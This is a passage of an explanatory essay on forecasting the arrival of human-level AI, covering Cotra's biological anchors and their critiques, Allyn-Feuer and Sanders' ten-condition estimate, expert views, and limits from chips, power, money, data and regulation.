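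At the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress had been disappointing, and turned to narrower tools for particular safety problems. According to Pachocki, nobody could explain a whole network in 2026 either. Models went from simple sums to the Riemann hypothesis while researchers could explain only a small part of what happened inside them. The models' progress therefore cannot have required understanding the finished systems, though using them safely may well require it.

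Developers also can't forecast a model's abilities the way they forecast its pretraining loss. The scaling laws gave them no reason to expect that ARC-AGI-3 scores, in the standard setup, would rise from about 8% with GPT-5.6 to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. A theory of intelligence would presumably let someone calculate this. Because there isn't one, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as a surprise, and nobody can promise that the next ability will arrive the same way.

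### What experts say

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on this question in March 2025. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI.

The survey had no question about whether a theory of cognition is missing, though people often cite this figure as if most experts thought so. A respondent who expected one more invention as useful as the transformer would have given the same answer as one who agreed with Deutsch. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the field. They answered when reasoning models were only a few months old, and it is unclear whether the way those models are trained counts as a "current approach".

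LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that language models are basically a dead end for superintelligence, a view he has held for years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, since it will be at least a key part of human-level AI and might be all of it. He suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, but his examples of past breakthroughs, the transformer and AlphaGo, both came from machine learning.

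Ilya Sutskever, a leading advocate of scaling when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, has moved furthest from the compute view. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with big computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, because models generalise dramatically worse than people. He still expected AI that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. LeCun, Hassabis and Sutskever all said these things before the mathematics results and before any model could play ARC-AGI-3. How much they should now change their views depends on how far one thinks those successes extend beyond checkable problems.

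Chollet has moved in the other direction. In June 2024 he complained that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years by drawing everyone into language models, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In December 2024 he called o3 a surprising and important advance, and in 2025 he said he had shortened his forecast for human-level AI from about ten years to five. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize was still telling visitors that new ideas were needed. By December 2026, Faisal reports, the organisers had accepted that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. They are now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

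Marcus has changed his mind least. He argues that if human-level AI had arrived, work on the Riemann hypothesis would not have needed a human guide. He is right that human-level AI has not arrived, but that doesn't show that the missing part is a theory of cognition.

### Measuring the need for understanding

Forecasters have no unit for measuring understanding, so they need indirect evidence. They could count the ideas that mattered most in the past and look at where each one came from.

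| Idea | Main source |
|---|---|
| Networks of artificial neurons | Simplified models of brain cells, from 1943 |
| Convolution | Studies of the visual cortex of cats |
| Reinforcement learning | The psychology of animal learning, and control theory |
| Backpropagation | Calculus, though a psychologist, David Rumelhart, helped to popularise it |
| Transformer | Engineering research on machine translation |
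| Chinchilla correction | Measurements of training runs |
| Training models to reason | Reinforcement learning applied to language models |

Brain science and psychology contributed a lot to the early ideas but very little, at least directly, to those since 2017. Even the early contributions were mostly facts about how brains are wired or how animals respond to reward, which engineers borrowed without a theory of thought. This measure is limited because someone else might list different inventions. The list also leaves out ideas that failed, and seven past inventions are weak evidence about what the next one will require.

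A more rigorous test of what neuroscience can add today would be to build a known brain mechanism into a modern model and measure the compute-equivalent gain at several model sizes. A gain that grew with scale would be strong evidence that developers were missing something the brain has. But researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so the published gains would look too good. Ideas have also passed from computer science to neuroscience. In the 1990s neuroscientists recognised a signal in dopamine cells because it matched a reinforcement learning algorithm that computer scientists had already invented. A resemblance between a brain and a successful program therefore doesn't show which field helped the other.

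Persistent failures offer the most direct evidence that new understanding is needed. Someone could choose a fixed set of tasks that people find easy, keep them out of training, and track scores as developers increase compute and change their methods. HumanSightBench's counting questions would be a reasonable start. But test-makers discard tasks once models can do them, so there will always be a current list of failures, even if no single failure lasts. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 looked fundamental in May 2026 and had almost closed by September. Developers can also train on a weakness once it becomes well known, which removes the failure but may leave its cause in place.

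ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal expects in early 2027, could come close to settling the question if it measures invention. If general-purpose models again start near zero and reach human level within a year, with nothing in their design taken from a theory of how people invent, it would be very hard to maintain that such a theory is necessary. Years of low scores would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be a missing theory, a missing trick or too little compute. To show that a lack of understanding was the obstacle, somebody would have to build a system from an explicit theory of invention, and it would have to succeed where models with far more compute had failed.

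## Combining the conditions in a forecast

To estimate when AI will be smarter than people, forecasters have to combine compute, algorithms and its other requirements into a single number. Some convert all the requirements into compute, estimate how much is enough, and work out when a developer will have that much. Others list the things that have to happen, give each one a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known forecast based on compute gave even odds of such AI by about 2050, while the best-known forecast based on multiplying probabilities gave less than 1% by 2043.

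### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. This definition is based on impact, but a system that did nearly all intellectual work would probably meet it. The brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she asked how much computation went into "training" it.

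The answer depends on what counts as training, and she used six versions, or anchors:

- The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. That is about 10^9 seconds, so Carlsmith's central estimate gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the figure to 10^28, because human designs are usually much less efficient than nature's and because training runs not far below 10^24 had already failed to transform anything.
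- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a roundworm.
- The genome anchor imagines a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, which learns from feedback that takes years to arrive.
- Three neural network anchors imagine a network of 2020 design, scaled up until it does about as much computation per second as a brain. It would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters.

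The neural network anchors differ in their horizon, which is how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A few words are enough to judge whether a model writes grammatical English. Judging whether it runs a company well might take years. Cotra's formula is:

training compute = F × H × N

Cotra estimated training compute as F × H × N, where F is the computation per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. She set F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate. In the middle of the medium range of horizons, H is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, or roughly a working day, and N is about 10^14. The training compute is then 10^16 × 3 × 10^4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 10^11 times GPT-3's.

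In Epoch AI's summary, the weights Ajeya Cotra gave the biological anchors add up to 90%. The other 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low.

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Years for better methods to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 |
| Short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 15% | 3 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 |
| Medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 |
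| Long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10^38 | 20% | 2 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 |

Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The short-horizon and long-horizon versions of an otherwise identical network differ by a factor of ten million.

### From an anchor to a date

Her spreadsheet assumes that in 2025 the most expensive training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which makes 4 × 10^26 FLOP. After that, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and spending doubles every 2 years. A simplified version of the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor goes like this:

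1. The gap in 2025 is 3 × 10^34 / (4 × 10^26), or 75 million. That is about 26 doublings.
2. Cheaper hardware supplies 1/2.5 = 0.4 doublings a year, spending supplies 0.5, and better algorithms supply 0.5. The total is 1.4 doublings a year.
3. Closing the gap takes 26 / 1.4, or just under 19 years, so the date is about 2044.

The same steps give 2029 for the lifetime anchor, 2037 for the short horizon, 2044 for the genome, 2052 for the long horizon and 2059 for evolution. Adding the weights in date order gives 5% by 2029, 20% by 2037 and 60% by 2044, so the median is 2044.

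The full model gives later dates because it limits how far each trend can go. Spending on a single training run stops growing at 1% of the largest economy's output, which it would reach in the early 2040s, and better algorithms can cut the compute requirement by at most a factor of 100 to 100,000, depending on the anchor. These limits move the long-horizon date to the early 2060s and the evolution date to the late 2070s. Cotra also let the trends flatten gradually and treated each anchor as a wide range. Her published result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

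In this calculation, the date depends less on the anchors' estimates of the compute requirement than on the growth rate. A 1,000-fold error in the requirement, or ten doublings, moves the date by only about seven years, while a 50% error in the growth rate moves it by a decade or more. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement, for which estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the growth rates.

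### Whether the requirement can be known

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected a year later in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and with Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer. He says the date depends on three things: how much computing power there is, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can chart only the first, and not knowing even one of the other two is enough to ruin the prediction.

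Yudkowsky's example is Moravec, who projected in 1988 that a supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second by 2010. One reached that speed in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow. Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought the example was unfair because Moravec seemed to expect AI to have its big effects between 2010 and 2030.

Cotra included improving knowledge as a steady fall in the compute required. Yudkowsky argued that the knowledge that matters might not take this form, and that the first successful design might work so differently that her parameters don't describe it. He also doubted that the design she described would work, and suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.

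Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that this objection misunderstands the model's purpose. The model estimates when one brute-force route will become affordable. By then, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date. A new kind of AI would bring the date forward, which is consistent with an upper limit. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he finds the method useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

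Cotra agreed that the method was likely to give dates that were too late, but she also thought it left out obstacles such as missing data and regulation, so she treated 2050 as a rough central estimate. She expected the model's estimate of the chance of AI to be too high for the next few years and too low several decades out.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply about upper limits. A limit holds only if the brute-force route works, and he thought it probably didn't. So far, the evidence favors Karnofsky, because models descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond GPT-4. But they used new training methods as well as more compute, so nobody has tested the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind. Treating the forecast as a limit also makes it much less useful for deciding what to do now, because a limit of 2050 is compatible with both 2028 and 2045.

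Carl Shulman, also responding to the essay, gave a different defence of putting compute first. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so most of the change in AI probably came from compute. Vanessa Kosoy answered that even a constant number of researchers would keep finding new algorithms. She also asked how much extra compute would let an old chess-style search method match AlphaGo, or let Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, match GPT-3. If no realistic amount would be enough, the improvement has no sensible equivalent in compute, and a model that measures everything in compute can't account for it.

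### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) checks Cotra's forecast against what happened, using a report card that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra did well on the parts that critics had found strangest. AI improved mainly in the way she described, and the extreme high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

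The growth rates were the problem:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column.)

On these numbers, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured in logarithms. The medium-horizon anchor requires 10^11 times as much compute as GPT-3 used in 2020. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 20 years, in 2040, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in less than 11, in 2031. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed AI to speed up its own development. Its median was 2043, but when Crox put Epoch AI's rates into it, the result was 2030.

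Alexander may be a little generous to Cotra. The rates in her spreadsheet for the years after 2025 multiply to growth of only about 2.6-fold a year, because she expected spending to slow. Judged by those rates, her errors on compute and on algorithms are about equally large.

Cotra had taken her rate for algorithms mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the required compute halved every 16 months. She then slowed this to a halving every two or three years, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear tests. That adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the error on algorithms. The rest came from relying on a single study of an old and fairly easy task. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

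The correct rate is still in dispute, with published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from under 2-fold to 60-fold a year. Using that whole range would spread the dates over decades. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, made the related criticism that the model used single values for its growth rates, so its forecast was overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the medians many forecasters gave in 2026.

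Cotra's model also counts only the compute for the finished training run, which may be the wrong measure if Kaplan is right about the importance of research compute. In her spreadsheet, the largest run in 2025 uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP, at least four times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The method could have produced the right answer all along with different inputs, which is perhaps the most awkward fact about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group, recalls changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, its users don't admit that they start from a hunch and look for inputs that fit. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his hunch. Both can be right, since the model doesn't supply a date by itself, but it helped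 people identify which numbers to argue about. That argument has since moved in a sensible direction.

### Multiplying ten conditions

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, took the other approach in 2023. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

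| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
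| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The target is harder to reach than human-level AI, which needn't include robots. Taking out the robots raises the result to about 0.7%.

The lowest number, the 16% for running costs, is in effect an estimate of compute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought meeting this condition would take roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in cost or efficiency. At Carlsmith's central estimate, an hour of a brain's work is 10^15 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. That costs $9 at Cotra's assumed price for 2025, which is well under the limit. Someone who trusted Carlsmith might put this condition at 80% instead of 16%, which would raise the final probability from 0.4% to 2%. So a forecast with ten conditions can depend heavily on the same uncertain estimate of the brain's compute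 as Cotra's forecast does.

### When the conditions go together

Critics responded that anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying probabilities is valid, but people make two mistakes when they do it. They treat related events as independent, and they treat one way of reaching an outcome as the only way.

Suppose five technical steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Now suppose they all depend on whether AI research turns out to be easy or hard, and either is equally likely. If it's easy, each step has a 90% chance, and if it's hard, each has a 10% chance. Each step taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is

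0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 30%.

The correlation makes success about nine times as likely. A forecaster can get the same answer by multiplying, as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. The first step has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, research is probably easy, so the chance rises to 82% for the second step, 89% for the third, and about 90% for each of the last two. These probabilities also multiply to 30%.

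Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did this. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, applies to a world already on course for very capable AI, and they would have given a much lower figure otherwise. They also gave some risks, including war and regulation, higher probabilities in that world.

That answer is good in principle but very hard to apply. By the fifth step, a forecaster has to picture a world with plenty of good robots and affordable AI that can learn any job faster than a person. One critic doubted that the estimates described such a world, in which AI would presumably be helping to build the chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that this gets the order wrong. If the first such AI takes between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^35 operations to train, it can't help build the computers that train it. Earlier, weaker AI could help, but they expected it to make only a modest difference.

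The complaint about alternative routes is harder to answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their steps are general enough to cover any method, but their list includes five unlucky events that could stop AI and no lucky ones that could bring it about. A critic added three lucky events, each with a 5% chance of putting AI back on course. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to 14%. At 1% each, the total would be about 3%. The critic admitted that if AI is likely to miss 2043 by decades, a lucky event is less likely to rescue it than an unlucky one is to stop it. Even so, a forecast that rises eightfold when three 1% chances are added is too fragile to support a claim of "less than 1%".

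Another critic pointed out that the steps can make up for each other. If five quantities each have an even chance of being above average, there is only a 3% chance that all five are, but a 50% chance that their total is. Compute and algorithms work more like the total, because more of one makes up for less of the other. Effective compute accounts for this substitution, which a list of required events leaves out. A list is better for conditions that nothing can replace. For example, no gain in efficiency makes up for an enforced ban on the work, and a forecast measured only in compute in effect gives such a ban zero probability.

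### Data, chips, power, money and permission

Compute has its own conditions, since it requires manufacturing chips, generating electricity, paying for both, and having permission to use them. Training also requires data.

Chip production is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they can do as much computing as 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Running at 40% of their full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, 2 million H100s would perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about 70 times Kaplan's figure of 10^26 FLOP. The chip supply therefore doesn't seem to limit the size of the best American companies' training runs, though it can still limit their experiments and how many customers they serve.

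Chips are a much tighter limit in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the country's largest, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American export controls are part of the reason, so this is also the clearest current case of permission limiting AI.

Demand for electrical power rises with the number of chips. If each of those 800,000 TPUs needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, one quarter's shipments need 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Chips can arrive within months of being ordered, but new power plants and grid connections often take years. In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP were feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. Limited power probably won't stop AI progress suddenly, but it could easily slow the growth of a developer's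 compute from fourfold a year to two- or threefold.

Money limits how long compute can keep growing this fast. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth in spending at 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the largest training run would rise from $1 billion in 2025, Cotra's figure, to 1% of American output, or about $300 billion, in a little over six years. So spending growth has to slow by the early 2030s unless AI is earning enormous sums by then. This is why many forecasts put an unusually large share of their probability of human-level AI in the next few years. If it doesn't arrive while compute is growing this fast, the chance of it arriving in any given year should fall.

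Some kinds of data can also run short. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Since developers increase model size and data together, 20 times the text would support about 400 times the compute. Generated text and practice problems extend the supply, at least in mathematics and programming. Feedback is scarcer for work that takes months and has no clear right answer, such as choosing a research programme. This is Cotra's long-horizon problem, and METR's finding that models improve more slowly on such tasks suggests it already matters.

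Laws have done less to limit AI within the United States and Europe. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it doesn't forbid larger ones. This could change quickly. A forecaster can extend trends in chip supply and power, but a new law or treaty depends on a few decisions that might follow a single accident. Assigning a probability to such a change, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, is crude but better than leaving it out of the forecast.

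No single condition is clearly stopping the leading American companies at present. The most plausible limit is total computing capacity, which chips, power and money each constrain to some degree.

### A model with AI researchers in it

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its current model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces compute-based forecasts from Moravec and Kurzweil through Cotra to Davidson. Like Cotra, the group measures progress in effective compute, but its model differs from hers in two important ways.

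One forecast uses AI test results instead of estimates of the brain's computation. It is based on how METR's time horizons have lengthened as effective compute has grown, and on an estimate of how long a horizon AI would need to do a software engineer's whole job. This avoids guessing how many calculations it takes to match a synapse, but the forecast depends on the trend in time horizons continuing and on test tasks resembling real jobs.

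The model also calculates the rate of algorithmic progress instead of assuming a fixed one. The rate depends on researchers, human or AI, and compute for experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's equation, but also on how well the researchers choose experiments. If compute grows more slowly, algorithms improve more slowly too. Cotra's model had no such link, so halving its growth of compute would leave algorithms improving at the same pace.

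The AI Futures Project's main early milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. When the model came out, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029. Three months later, the group reported that he had moved it to mid-2028 and that his colleague Eli Lifland had made a similar change. A shift this large shows how much these dates still depend on the latest results. Human-level AI would come later, because it has to do every other kind of intellectual work too.

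The model would do badly if human-level AI needed an idea that the present trend doesn't lead to. Extending time horizons assumes that more of the same kind of progress is enough, just as Cotra assumed that a large enough network would work. A forecaster who isn't sure of that can borrow from both approaches, by multiplying the conditions along each route and then adding the routes together. Here is an example with invented numbers for the chance of human-level AI by 2035:

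| | Present methods are enough | A new insight is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the situation | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that developers succeed by 2035 if nothing stops them | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that law, war or shortages do not stop them | 75% | 75% |
| Product | 42% | 4.5% |

The total is 46.5%. Compute and algorithms share the second row, while permission has its own row because neither of them can replace it. The need for understanding goes in the first row and strongly affects the total. If someone kept every other number but gave present methods only a 40% chance of being enough, the total would be 33%. By comparison, extra compute that raised the second row from 80% to 90% would add only about 5 percentage points to the 46.5%.
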